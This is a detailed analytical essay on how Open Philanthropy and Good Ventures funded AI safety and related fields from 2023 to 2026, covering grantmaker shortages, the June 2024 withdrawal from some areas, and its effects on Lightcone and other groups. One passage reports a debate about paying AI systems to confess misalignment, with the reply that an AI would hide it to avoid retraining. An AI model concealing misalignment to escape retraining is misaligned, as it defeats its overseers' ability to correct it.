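Benchmarks did so well largely because Open Philanthropy had asked for them. Late in 2023 it requested proposals for benchmarks to test agents built on large language models, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, and for research to study and forecast the effects of language models on the world. Berger reported in March 2024 that both requests were still open. A year later he wrote that the US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the new benchmarks to measure whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with creating pandemics.

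Other teams at Open Philanthropy opened funding calls in 2024. The AI governance and policy team launched its first, on six subjects. The capacity-building team launched one for work that prepares people and institutions for the risks of very powerful AI, and another for programmes and events about global catastrophic risks. A policy institute or a training programme could therefore apply without knowing anyone at the funder.

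A group that wanted to do alignment research in general had no such call for proposals until the technical one in 2025. Before then, it could rewrite its plans as a benchmark project. A group already leaning toward benchmarks would have lost little, but one working on the theory of alignment would have had to do different research.

AI companies filled a small part of the gap. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on topics such as interpretability and how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Nonprofits, academics, students and independent researchers could apply. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had announced $10 million two months earlier, mainly for new ways to test models. Neither sum was likely to support many whole organisations for long.

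### One grantmaker for the technical field

Open Philanthropy had no general call for technical grant applications in 2023 because it had almost nobody to read them. From November 2022 to October 2023, Cotra was its only staff member who worked mainly on technical AI safety grants. At the end of that period, the capacity-building team had eight people, and the biosecurity and AI governance teams had five each.

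The people running the technical programme had also changed several times. By about 2021 Nick Beckstead ran a team of three, with part-time help from Asya Bergal, but all three left for other roles that year. Karnofsky then handled the larger grants himself, including Redwood Research's, and Bergal handled the smaller ones, until both moved on to other work. Cotra took over in autumn 2022 and spent the first months on applications from people who had lost FTX money, so more normal grantmaking began only in late January 2023. An alignment group that started in early 2021 could have had to convince three different grantmakers in its first two years.

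Cotra noted that technical grants were considerably larger in 2022 and 2023 than in the several years before, even though fewer people worked on them. Across all of Open Philanthropy's work on catastrophic risks, grants grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the number of programme staff doubled, so each person was responsible for about three and a half times as much money. Berger concluded in 2024 that the organisation had hired too slowly.

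Groups found it hard to get Open Philanthropy's attention. In Cotra's view, a well-staffed team would know the most promising 5% to 30% of the people and groups in its field, hear about most plausible new applicants, and have time to consider a large share of them properly. It would also check what its large grants had achieved. Cotra wrote that the technical team had "absolutely nowhere near that level of coverage" and had not had time to open application forms or get to know academics who might work on safety.

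Existing grantees and people referred by trusted advisers took up much of the remaining time. Founders of new research organisations were at a further disadvantage because Open Philanthropy had no settled policy on when to fund them. Each case needed more thought than a grant to an academic, and the bar was higher. According to Todd, Open Philanthropy could also easily miss new organisations that needed less than $250,000 or a quick answer.

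Most of Cotra's grants went to groups that had not existed before 2021, or to research that had only recently become feasible. By mid-October 2023 these grants totaled about $25 million for the year, or around 15 grants at Open Philanthropy's average grant size. Cotra's decisions strongly influenced which new alignment groups could hire. If Cotra misjudged a line of research, a group working on it had no second technical grantmaker at Open Philanthropy to approach.

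Peter Favaloro, who took over the technical grants in late 2024, agreed that they had been "too bottlenecked by our grantmaking capacity", which depended on hiring people with technical knowledge. But he also said that when his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. More staff might therefore not have led to many more grants straight away.

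The two shortages probably made each other worse. Apollo Research reported in 2023 that many more people met a reasonable hiring standard than it could employ, so people wanted to do this work. But few of them would leave a job to write a detailed plan for a new organisation without knowing whether anyone would read it, so a funder that waits for finished plans will see few.

The shortage of staff also partly reflected the organisation's priorities. Berger admitted in 2025 that technical spending had grown too slowly, which he attributed mainly to the difficulty of hiring senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. He thought the organisation had been slow to see that progress in AI was making such research more useful. Because Open Philanthropy was the largest source of money in the field, this mistake held back more funding than it would have if there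 had been a dozen comparable funders.

Hiring remained difficult. In 2024 Open Philanthropy looked for a senior outsider with long technical experience but didn't find one. That year Cotra decided to focus on tracking what AI systems could do. In 2026, Coefficient Giving still wrote in a job advert that "our biggest constraint is people, not funding." By then, each grantmaker working on catastrophic risks was responsible for more than $10 million a year on average, less than half of what Cotra had handled in the first nine and a half months of 2023.

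All of this depended on the wealth of one couple. By March 2024, Open Philanthropy's available assets had recovered only half of their 2022 losses. Moskovitz was gradually moving his money out of Meta, which reduced the risk of another such fall. The organisation hoped to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years if it could find enough grants that met the higher bar it had set after FTX's collapse.

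The donors were also taking a closer interest in where the money went. Berger wrote in March 2024 that Tuna in particular wanted to be more involved, and that Moskovitz had been thinking more about philanthropy. Some decisions that staff would until recently have made on their own would now reflect the couple's views.

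## June 2024: Good Ventures leaves some grant areas

In June 2024, three months after Berger's warning, the couple's views changed what Open Philanthropy could fund. Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes", small areas of work within the fields it supported. Together they made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of its grants in any one field. It would not leave any programme entirely, and it still expected its total giving to rise, but by default it would not enter new causes in the near term.

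Good Ventures paid out $575 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendations in 2023, so the first limit would mean less than about $29 million a year. The second would allow at most about $6 million of cuts in AI safety, where Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million in 2024. A cut of that size would be small for the field, but it could end the main grants of five groups that each get $1 million a year from Good Ventures.

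Good Ventures had added new areas quickly to reach a "spend-down" rate, a pace of giving that would eventually use up the whole fortune. Each new area took up time from Good Ventures' leaders, and they had not planned for this properly. The leaders now wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that they believed in more. Good Ventures had already told the affected grantees. It apologised to them and wrote that the decision did not reflect the value of their work. It expected to miss some good opportunities and hoped other donors would take them up.

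Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, also apologised for his organisation's part in not seeing the change coming. He called heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophes. He thought more donors would give groups other income and relieve Good Ventures of some of the work that comes with being by far the largest funder. In the meantime, Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any grant likely to take up much of Good Ventures' attention. Berger expected this to leave better unfunded projects for other donors to support, and he brought forward his plans to advise them.

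### Which areas it left

Neither organisation published a list of the grant areas Good Ventures was leaving, though several readers immediately asked for one. Donors who wanted to fund those areas had to piece the list together from comments by grantees, staff and Moskovitz.

The evidence that Good Ventures left a grant area is strongest for work on invertebrates and wild animals. Moskovitz gave insect welfare as an example of work he wasn't convinced by, and several grantees separately reported losing support for work on shrimp, insects or wild animals.

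Digital minds are just as certain, because Berger named them. Research on digital minds asks whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. But Berger described it as an area his staff had wanted to explore, so this was mainly a refusal to start. (In October 2025 Berger reported that Good Ventures was open to it after all.)

This topic overlaps with alignment. In the comments under Berger's post, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that people might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by finding out what AI systems want and paying them to reveal that they are misaligned. Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted this would work, because an AI would suspect that its developers were tricking it into confessing so they could retrain it. A group that wanted to test Greenblatt's idea in 2024 would have been doing both kinds of research and could not have told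 from the announcement whether it was eligible.

Good Ventures also stopped funding at least part of the rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in careful reasoning, many of whom worried about AI long before that was common. Habryka, whose nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure belongs to this community, inferred, partly from an email he received, that Lightcone could no longer get a grant even for work on AI safety. Moskovitz more or less confirmed the withdrawal when he wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for that community, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value). It is much less clear how far the withdrawal went, because the community has no membership list and nobody published a rule for deciding which groups were too close to it.

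There is good evidence that Good Ventures ruled out funding some, but not all, right-of-centre AI policy work. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-centre advocacy on AI. He said it had told his team this "some time ago", so the restriction may be older than the June announcement.

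The evidence for other items is weaker. Berger wrote in a 2025 update that Good Ventures had become more open to macrostrategy, the study of very broad questions about humanity's future, which implies that it had been less open before. One commenter listed gene editing but didn't know whether that included its use against malaria. A programme for teenagers reported that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding community building among high-school students, but that may have been Open Philanthropy's own policy, unrelated to the donors' decision.

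Good Ventures did not drop technical alignment research. Moskovitz wrote that he felt "more than fully occupied with AI Safety" and that the subject deserved more of the couple's attention. Later in 2024 Habryka guessed that many of the people and groups who had built the field could no longer get money through Open Philanthropy. He included Redwood Research, though he was quite uncertain about it, and the Alignment Research Center, which he believed had a conflict of interest with one of the grantmakers. Redwood has since received its $36 million grant, and Muehlhauser replied that Open Philanthropy had funded the Alignment Research Center before and would do so again if it needed the money. An ordinary alignment group was therefore unlikely to lose funding over its research topic, but it still could over the people or ideas it was associated with.

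### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz answered questions at length under Berger's post. According to Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), the notes to a podcast interview with Habryka, he later deleted his account, so copies of the discussion show his comments as anonymous. Other commenters were also anonymous, but Moskovitz's profile shows many of his comments under his name, including those on insects and on wanting control over his grants.

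His first reason was limited time and energy. The couple had grown used to having almost unlimited capital, he wrote, and had assumed their other resources were unlimited too. He spent some energy on nearly every area they funded, and found this harder when he lacked conviction. For example, he had thought for a long time about whether money for insects would do more good if it went to chickens, cows or pigs, and still wasn't persuaded. The sums were small but growing, and similar small areas kept appearing. He preferred to let someone who felt strongly about insects take over.

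One commenter doubted this and asked why digital minds would take up so much more of a donor's capacity than technical AI safety grants. The commenter suspected that "limited capacity" was a polite way of saying that the couple didn't believe in the work. Good Ventures' statement that it wanted strategies its leaders were "more bought in" on partly supports this. But both explanations can be true, because a donor may be willing to spend time defending a project he believes in, or reading about its failures, but feel that the time is wasted when he doubts the project.

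Moskovitz also described burdens that didn't depend on the size of a grant. He worried that research on digital minds would make people think the case for AI safety depended on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He didn't object to the research itself and hoped another donor would fund it and help explain it to the public. He also mentioned his anxiety about retribution for the couple's work in national politics, which he accepted because he believed in that work.

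He had once suggested giving a large sum to an independent body and letting it choose the grants. This might have avoided these problems, but his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible. He gave an example from San Francisco, where many people disliked him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, though he hadn't voted for Boudin. In 2019 the foundation had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that supported Boudin in later years. A public statement explaining this did little to help.

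His last reason was that he had come to disagree with the results of past grants. He and his colleagues had first tried to remove only the grants that caused problems, but he couldn't predict how a grant would turn out from his impressions when it was made. He also couldn't leave the choice to his advisers: "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either." So he cut whole categories, choosing those where his conviction was low and the possible trouble was greatest. He accepted that this would lose some good projects.

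Habryka had guessed that the couple was most concerned about work that was bad for their public image, or "weird" in ways that might cause them other problems. Moskovitz first called this basically right, then took it back when readers concluded that he meant public relations. He complained that people kept ignoring his other reasons and asked them to quote him instead of paraphrasing.

The argument resumed in 2025 in the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. One reader thought Habryka's account left out the possibility that Moskovitz felt morally responsible for the effects of his funding and found it draining to answer for projects he had no time to examine. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had confirmed the broad outline and was objecting to particular misreadings.

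Reputation clearly mattered, but on its own it doesn't explain the choice of areas well. Another commenter pointed out in 2024 that most of the bad press about effective altruism concerned FTX and AI risk, and Good Ventures kept funding work on AI risk. Few journalists had written about shrimp welfare, which it stopped funding. Moskovitz answered that he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations, meaning that fewer projects give critics fewer targets. That reasoning would justify cutting almost any area, so he probably cut the ones he lacked conviction in.

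### Habryka's objections

Habryka's main complaint was that the announcement misdescribed the change. He argued that a funder reducing its number of priorities should still support anyone who does good work on those that remain. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which remained a priority, but it had been excluded anyway. To Habryka, this looked like a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions. He asked Moskovitz to let Open Philanthropy judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk, or to evaluate it himself if he had the time.

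Moskovitz replied that he lacked time and couldn't know everyone in the community, and that a rule drawn in "broad strokes" was the only practical way to get rid of enough of the problems. He largely conceded Habryka's description but defended the policy. Habryka said he hadn't meant to accuse anyone of lying, but he still thought Berger's post should have made the nature of the policy clearer.

The underlying disagreement was about the rationalists' habit of "decoupling", which means judging an idea separately from the person who holds it and from its social consequences. Moskovitz thought the habit had turned into a purity test that brought people with fringe opinions into the community as long as they were right about one unpopular thing. He didn't want to discover that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed. Habryka answered that the community was very selective about whom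 it respected, and that any good forum will host people its founders dislike. They disagreed partly about facts, but a donor can reasonably refuse to fund a forum because it might host people he loathes, even if the forum does more good than harm.

Habryka also warned of a chilling effect, in which people who don't know where the line is stay well away from it and researchers avoid conclusions that might embarrass the donor. Moskovitz accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions" on the staff Habryka knew, wrote that he had not intended it, and promised to try to reduce it. He added that Open Philanthropy had fired nobody over the matter and that many of its employees probably agreed with Habryka.

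Later evidence on the chilling effect is mixed. Muehlhauser posted a colleague's collection of cases in which Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees had criticised leading AI companies. Some entries were mistakes, as they came from journalists Open Philanthropy had never funded. The rest show that grantees felt free to criticise those companies, but not whether they felt free to criticise Good Ventures. Habryka, who had already lost his funding, said that criticising Good Ventures was riskier.

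His third objection was that Tallinn, Buterin and others had put money into AI safety because they were attracted by a community willing to think about strange questions, such as mind uploading or the suffering of wild animals. He argued that if Good Ventures stopped funding work on them, fewer thoughtful people and fewer rich donors would join. Moskovitz doubted that these donors had needed Open Philanthropy's grants to get involved. He had seen the movement become less attractive to other funders over the same years and thought its stranger projects were part of the reason.

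MIRI's history gives some support to each view. Buterin's gift shows that unusual work can attract large donations, but MIRI already had individual donors before Open Philanthropy's first grant. Donors who stayed away because the work seemed strange leave no record, and Moskovitz named none.

### Did Good Ventures exclude the political right?

In late 2024 a commenter reposted Habryka's claim that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center". Habryka attributed this to Moskovitz's activity in the Democratic Party. He feared that policy groups would avoid Republicans rather than risk losing all their funding, and that this would make AI a more partisan issue.

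Zach Robinson replied only "This is false," and other people supplied the evidence. One commenter pointed to Civita, a think tank that Open Philanthropy supported to work with conservative lawmakers in Norway. Habryka answered that he had been talking about American politics. Another commenter mentioned three grants to the Niskanen Center, a centrist group with libertarian roots, for its work on immigration, and a 2021 grant to the American Conservative Union's centre for criminal justice. These grants show that Open Philanthropy had not always avoided the right, but they provide little evidence about AI policy after the donors changed course.

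Habryka gave a language model the list of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants and asked it to look for right-of-centre American policy groups. He concluded that there were no public counterexamples. Someone then suggested asking the same question about the left. The model's answer included global health charities, animal charities and a campaign for more housing, which Habryka himself considered a poor result. The test sorted charities too badly to settle the question. And if the grants contained few openly political groups of either kind, finding none on the right would prove little.

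Muehlhauser's account is more informative because he recommended such grants. He confirmed the restriction but called its boundaries fuzzy and "pretty far" from what Habryka had described. He said Good Ventures still funded plenty of work that dealt with Republicans, including a fellowship programme, and his team regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to other donors. Millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for this work, he said, but his team had searched for years and found only a few projects that were good enough.

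Habryka replied that the team didn't know most of the people who could do it. The two explanations can both be true. If founders on the right believe that the largest funder will reject them, they won't apply, and the funder's staff will see a shortage of good applicants. A commenter named Jason did not blame Good Ventures for refusing work that conflicted with its values, but he argued that such an important funder should say clearly what it won't support, so that people can decide whether to start a project in that area or earn money to fund one.

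Habryka's strong claim is therefore wrong, although politics did play some role. Good Ventures refused to fund some right-of-centre AI advocacy, and Moskovitz listed "political influence" among the things he had less of than money. Neither fact shows that he imposed the restriction to protect his standing among Democrats, since he may simply have disliked the policies being advocated.

### When the adviser's approval is not enough

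Before these changes, a group that persuaded Open Philanthropy's staff could usually expect funding. Now it also had to avoid areas the donors had left. Berger confirmed that Good Ventures had not relied on his staff to weigh the costs and benefits of leaving those areas. Habryka predicted the loss of a "non-trivial" part of the most valuable grants and called the shift huge. Berger accepted "non-trivial" but thought "huge" was a matter of judgment.

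Suppose the staff recommend every group they expect to do at least 10 units of good per dollar. A group rated 15 in an area the donors have left gets no grant, while a group rated 11 in a permitted area still gets one. Another donor can then do more good by funding the first group than by adding to the second. This is why Berger expected the best unfunded projects to be better than before.

If a grant area takes the donors 20 hours a year whatever its size, one that receives $20 million takes one hour per million dollars, and one that receives $500,000 takes 40. A couple short of time will therefore want to drop the small areas first, even though that saves very little money. This fits the announcement, in which the cuts came to less than 5% of the grants and the main complaint was about being stretched too thin. It also suggests that donors can most easily drop a new line of research while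 it is still small.

Staff may also avoid proposing borderline grants, for example when a grant is small and they expect a long argument over it. Aceso Under Glass reports Habryka's claim that a project had to be *obviously* low in reputational risk, because Open Philanthropy's employees had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. This is one side's account, since Open Philanthropy declined to join the podcast and sent only a written reply. But it is consistent with Berger's higher bar for grants that might need the donors' attention, and with the fact that almost every grant the staff conditionally approve gets paid.

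All this makes a rejection harder to interpret. Habryka wrote that, until 2023, a refusal from Open Philanthropy usually meant that most of its staff thought the project was less cost-effective than the ones they recommended. Muehlhauser denied that this had ever been true, saying that staff often disagreed and never decided by majority vote. Habryka insisted that other employees had told him otherwise. Whatever the earlier practice was, when Open Philanthropy turned down a group after June 2024, neither the group nor other donors who saw the refusal could still be sure whether the group needed a better plan or a different donor.

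When Good Ventures would not fund a project, Open Philanthropy could still recommend it to other donors. Muehlhauser wrote that his colleagues working on catastrophic risks advised more than 20 donors besides Good Ventures and had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from them in the past year, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding. Habryka thought this made little difference because, he said, Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser disputed the figure, particularly for AI policy, where Habryka agreed that it might be much lower.

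Other donors supplied 15% of the money in 2024, across all causes, which suggests that Habryka's estimate of 95% from Good Ventures was too high. He wanted to count only gifts that would not have happened without Open Philanthropy's advice. That is reasonable, but his estimate then holds only if the advice caused less than about 30% of those donors' gifts.

Moskovitz wanted this second route to grow. He argued that his power over Open Philanthropy came from the lack of other donors, not from his seat on its board, and offered to give up the seat. Habryka doubted that a new donor could rely on independent advice from people who had spent years learning what Moskovitz would accept. He suggested that a donor with more than about $200 million should hire some of the staff away and set up a separate organisation. The existing donors were free to disagree with the advice. According to Muehlhauser,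 each declined most of the projects his team sent them, though often one of them would fund a given project.

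## 2024 to 2026: what happened to the groups that lost funding

Good Ventures didn't name the groups it had stopped funding, so most of the evidence about them comes from the groups themselves. A handful of them answered a late 2024 EA Forum thread, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* Most worked on animal welfare, one ran a programme for teenagers, and none did technical alignment research. The answers are unlikely to be a fair sample, because people who need donations have a reason to describe their losses in public, which those hoping to win a funder back have reason to avoid.

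Of the groups that lost funding, Lightcone Infrastructure published the fullest account of what happened, in two long appeals for donations. Many alignment researchers rely on Lightcone, though it isn't an alignment research group itself. It runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where they publish much of their work, and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley that has hosted MATS.

### Lightcone before June 2024

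In September 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $4.5 million over two years to Lightcone, according to Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure*. Lightcone was then running LessWrong and a shared office. Money was plentiful, and the FTX Future Fund encouraged it to expand aggressively. Lightcone bought a hotel for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million more turning it into the Lighthaven campus. FTX never gave any money for the campus. The mortgage interest was $1 million a year.

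After FTX collapsed, its estate sued Lightcone Infrastructure. Lightcone said in its first appeal that it returned about half of what it had received from the Future Fund and spent 15% on legal fees, which left it about a third. Tallinn and a partner organisation supplied $1.7 million for the settlement, partly as an advance on later gifts. Tallinn expects to pay only half of whatever his fund's advisers recommend for Lightcone and count the other half toward the advance, until $1.29 million has been covered. The advisers would have to recommend about $2.6 million before Lightcone could receive its grants in full again.

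Open Philanthropy began to withdraw from Lightcone in 2023, well before Good Ventures' announcement. That year it recommended another $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an exit grant for everything else Lightcone did.

Lightcone's exit grant was small, worth about two months of its 2022 support, although that support had also paid for LessWrong, which Open Philanthropy was still funding. Future of Research, the science group that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding earlier, received a final grant worth a full year of its previous support.

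The cut also set back Lightcone's search for other donors. In the comments under Open Philanthropy's 2024 notice, Habryka wrote that the cut was a large part of why he had stopped working on Lightspeed Grants. He had wanted Lightspeed to become a service through which donors other than Tallinn could fund important work.

Lightcone's spending fell during 2023 from about $8 million a year to about $3 million. Individual donors kept the organization going. Buterin and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, each gave $1 million, together equal to about two thirds of a year's reduced budget.

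### Two appeals for donations

When Good Ventures stopped funding the rationalist community in 2024, Lightcone also lost its funding for LessWrong. Habryka understood the rule to exclude organisations that did almost any rationalist community building, even if their other work qualified. He estimated very roughly that Lightcone was left with a sixth of its 2022 funding. He assumed that FTX, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn's fund had each provided a third, counted the first two as gone, and halved the last because of the settlement.

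Lightcone also could not rely on Tallinn's fund as much as most groups could. About half of the advisers who recommend the fund's grants typically had to stay out of decisions about Lightcone because they were friends with its staff. Tallinn gave Lightcone $513,500 through the fund in 2024 (Longterm Wiki, *Grant ASUgIfQ3EV*, 2026), enough to cover about two months of its spending. Lightcone had never applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, because Habryka spent 10% to 20% of his time helping to run it.

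LessWrong could not support itself either. The site had about 20 million views a year, and advertising would bring in about $2 per thousand views, or $40,000 a year. Running and developing the site cost more than $1 million.

By late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and expected to spend $3 million over the next 12 months, so it had enough money for about 24 days at that rate. A third of the $3 million was a mortgage interest payment due that November, which it had postponed until March. Habryka told donors that the first million raised would keep Lightcone going until May 2025, the second until November, and the third until the end of the year.

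The appeal raised just over $2 million, and further gifts during 2025 made up the rest. Lighthaven cost about $3.6 million that year, including its regular interest payment, and earned about $3.2 million from events. Donors gave almost exactly the $3.1 million needed to cover the $400,000 difference, another $1.7 million for LessWrong and other projects, and the postponed $1 million of interest.

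This left Lightcone Infrastructure with no reserve. In December 2025 it appealed for donations again, with less than a month of funding left. It needed about $2 million to continue as before in 2026 and hoped for $3 million. If it raised less than $1.4 million, Habryka expected to close the organisation and start selling Lighthaven. Tallinn's fund promised to add 12.5% to donations, up to $325,000.

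By June 2026, supporters had given $1,457,155 through Lightcone Infrastructure's online page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*. By August the total had risen by only $1,200, and the page listed 69 supporters, who had given an average of about $21,000. Even an appeal to the whole community had to rely on some large gifts. If Tallinn's fund applied its match to all of this money, the total would be about $1.64 million, enough for Lightcone to avoid closure but not to continue unchanged. That total excludes any shares, cryptocurrency or cash given by other routes.

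Lighthaven was also about to lose its biggest customer, MATS, which was moving its summer programme elsewhere. MATS had paid about $1.2 million in 2025, more than a third of the campus's revenue. Open Philanthropy had long been one of MATS's funders, so even without direct grants, Lighthaven probably still got some of its revenue from Good Ventures through MATS's rent.

### Was the withdrawal to blame?

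Lightcone was in trouble partly because it had bought an expensive property in a boom, and because FTX's collapse cost it money and took up a year of Habryka's attention. But if Open Philanthropy had kept funding it at the rate of its 2023 grant for LessWrong and new projects, about $1.3 million a year, Lightcone would have had to raise $700,000 for 2026 instead of $2 million.

Some people thought Lightcone should have spent less. One commenter suggested halving its salaries, which came to $1.4 million for six people. That would have saved $700,000, less than a quarter of the $3 million Lightcone sought in late 2024. Habryka's policy was to pay staff about 70% of what they could earn in industry, so halved salaries would have left them with about a third. Another critic, Mikhail Samin, recommended against donating, partly because LessWrong alone would cost much less to run than Lightcone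 as a whole. That is a fair point about Lightcone's other projects, but it doesn't explain why Good Ventures would no longer fund LessWrong either.

The adviser's staff still saw value in LessWrong. Eli Rose, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker who had worked on several of the grants to Lightcone, wrote that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for AI safety and would probably remain so for some years. In a 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy had estimated the cost of a unit of impact at $46 for LessWrong, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours. Lightcone chose this evidence for its own appeals, and none of it covers Lighthaven. Still, a funder's employee rarely gives public praise to a group that the funder can't support, and Rose's praise makes this a clear case of donors overruling their adviser rather than an ordinary rejection.

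Lightcone found one new source of income in July 2026, when it launched Lightcone Commons, a platform on which donors share applications and split the cost of grants they all like. Donors pay Lightcone 3% of what they give, with a lower rate for large donors. Habryka expected a first round of about $20 million, which would bring in up to $600,000 before administrative costs. Lightcone Commons had completed that round by November 2026.

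The provisional list of donors included Moskovitz, with about $5 million for the first round. Two years earlier he had said he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community. His plan was consistent with that, because donors on the platform control where their own money goes and he was not making a grant to Lightcone. But if he went ahead, he would have paid Lightcone a service fee of up to $150,000.

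### The Shrimp Welfare Project's quick replacement

The Shrimp Welfare Project looked more vulnerable than Lightcone. It works to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp, partly by providing electrical stunners for slaughter. Open Philanthropy supplied 80% to 90% of its funding, and Good Ventures then stopped funding invertebrate welfare altogether.

Within about half a year, the project had a replacement funder. The Navigation Fund, McCaleb's foundation, planned to fill the gap until at least the end of 2026. The project's last Open Philanthropy grant ran to the end of 2025, so this added about a year of funding, which covered overheads and a few stunners.

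The project had about 18 months between the announcement and the end of its grant. At Coefficient Giving's pace, a large grant from a new funder takes perhaps seven months to arrange, so the project could have failed once and tried again. Lightcone, with less than a month of runway, couldn't have waited for even one such grant. The project could also make additional donors the simple offer that, once someone else had paid the overheads, their money could be spent directly on stunners.

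Above all, the project found a single donor who liked the work and could afford nearly all of it. This made the replacement quick but did little to reduce the project's dependence. If the Navigation Fund matched Open Philanthropy's support, it would also provide 80% to 90% of the budget. The project said it wanted to stop relying on one funder, but a group about to lose most of its income will naturally take the large grant first and look for other funders later.

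Other animal groups turned to the same fund. It filled the funding gap at Wild Animal Initiative, which studies wild animal welfare, and agreed to sustain the insect work at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Both commitments ran through 2026, like the one to the Shrimp Welfare Project. If the fund reversed its decisions, all three groups could lose their replacement money at the same time.

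The scientists whose research on insect sentience Open Philanthropy had funded were in a weaker position, since each would have had to find a new donor separately. The Arthropoda Foundation began raising money for them as a group, but by late 2024 it had not replaced all the funding they had received from Good Ventures.

### Digital minds and the reopening of October 2025

Good Ventures stopped funding Rethink Priorities' work on invertebrates and wild animals, much of which it had supported over the previous 18 months. The Navigation Fund saved the insect research, but the other projects in those areas had no secure funding at the end of 2024.

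A member of the organisation also believed that it had lost significant funding for research on digital minds, but called this estimate speculative. The loss is hard to measure because Good Ventures had declined to enter the field, so it may have consisted largely of grants that Open Philanthropy's staff would otherwise have recommended. Funders don't give notice or exit grants for money they never promised. Rethink Priorities had raised some money elsewhere by the time it answered the EA Forum thread, but it had no long-term commitments and worried most about what would happen after the next year or two.

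In an update dated 1 October 2025, Berger wrote that Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy projects, and work in a couple of smaller areas such as macrostrategy, case by case. He hoped to give clearer limits later.

The exclusion of digital minds lasted about 15 months, long enough for a group with a year's reserves and one main funder to run out of money. Even after the reopening, such a group couldn't have expected a grant right away, because Open Philanthropy was still deciding which team should handle the work and whether to hold an open call.

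Berger didn't consider the change a huge one in practice, because his staff could increasingly send good projects to other donors. But it could matter a lot to a group working on digital minds, because a new field has few specialist donors. A researcher choosing a career in 2024 couldn't have known that the largest donor would reverse its decision the following year. Some people presumably chose other subjects in the meantime, and not all of them will return now that funding has reopened.

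The update didn't mention the rationalist community. Two months later, Lightcone wrote that Coefficient Giving's staff still couldn't recommend grants to it because of their funders' political and reputational constraints.

### Leaf and the policy on teenagers

Leaf, a programme for teenagers, also lost funding. Its director attributed part of its shortage of money to Open Philanthropy's policy on high-school students, which may have been separate from Good Ventures' June decision.

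The result was much the same for the group, which could have run an excellent programme and still been ineligible. The director knew of no funder who had stepped in, but said the EA Infrastructure Fund, a smaller grantmaker, was happy to support such work. The director also worked at that fund a few hours a week, which would be an obvious conflict of interest if Leaf applied. Habryka had the same difficulty with the Long-Term Future Fund. In a small field, people who run organisations often help run the funds too, so they cannot get some of the replacement money that is nominally available.

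Another programme for this age group, Non-trivial, was about $1 million short at the end of 2024, according to Todd. If two programmes need a new funder in the same year because of one policy, they will probably approach the same few donors.

### Technical alignment groups

Todd also named several AI safety groups that received little or no funding from Good Ventures at the time, but it isn't clear that the June withdrawal was the reason in any of these cases.

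Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety in earlier years but was no longer giving it money. Tallinn's fund gave the center $1.1 million and its political arm another $1.6 million. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, hadn't received an Open Philanthropy grant recently either. It had enough money for the short term, but its computing costs were growing very quickly. Todd didn't say why either group wasn't getting grants from Open Philanthropy.

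Todd did give a reason for agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. He said most of this work fell below Open Philanthropy's funding bar. This was an ordinary rejection, in which the staff judged that the money would do more good elsewhere. Todd acknowledged that they may have been wrong, but a group in this position could still hope to persuade them with better results. Lightcone, by contrast, couldn't get a grant even though it had already persuaded the staff.

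FAR.AI was eligible and did receive money, though Todd thought Open Philanthropy was probably underfunding technical groups like it.

Many groups that are refused funding can't tell whether they got an ordinary rejection or were excluded. Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, and its sister projects never received money from Open Philanthropy. One of the people involved thought the staff had at first found them too hard to understand. He speculated that by the time they were better established, the staff saw them as a risk to the funder's reputation because of the speakers at one of their conferences. The first explanation would make it an ordinary rejection and the second an exclusion, but anyone outside the funder would see only that no grant was made. Because the group never had the money, it doesn't appear in any count of those that lost it.

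I think the withdrawal probably did little direct harm to technical alignment groups. Good Ventures kept funding their field, and the clearest losses were in other areas. Indirect harm is harder to rule out, because these groups use Lightcone's website and campus and compete with the excluded groups for other donors' money.

### How much higher the bar became

Todd saw that competition while advising Tallinn's fund in 2024. He estimated that groups in the categories Good Ventures wasn't funding faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups did.

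If Open Philanthropy's bar is 10 units of good per dollar, as in the earlier example, a group that Good Ventures won't fund has to offer between 15 and 30 units per dollar to get a grant from someone else. The bar is higher because all the excluded groups apply to the same few funders, who don't have enough money to fund every good application.

Tallinn's fund had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in that round, but its advisers found so many strong applications that it gave more than $19 million. Todd still thought this fell short of what was needed. The fund also published a list of the groups it would have given more to with another $5 million or $10 million.

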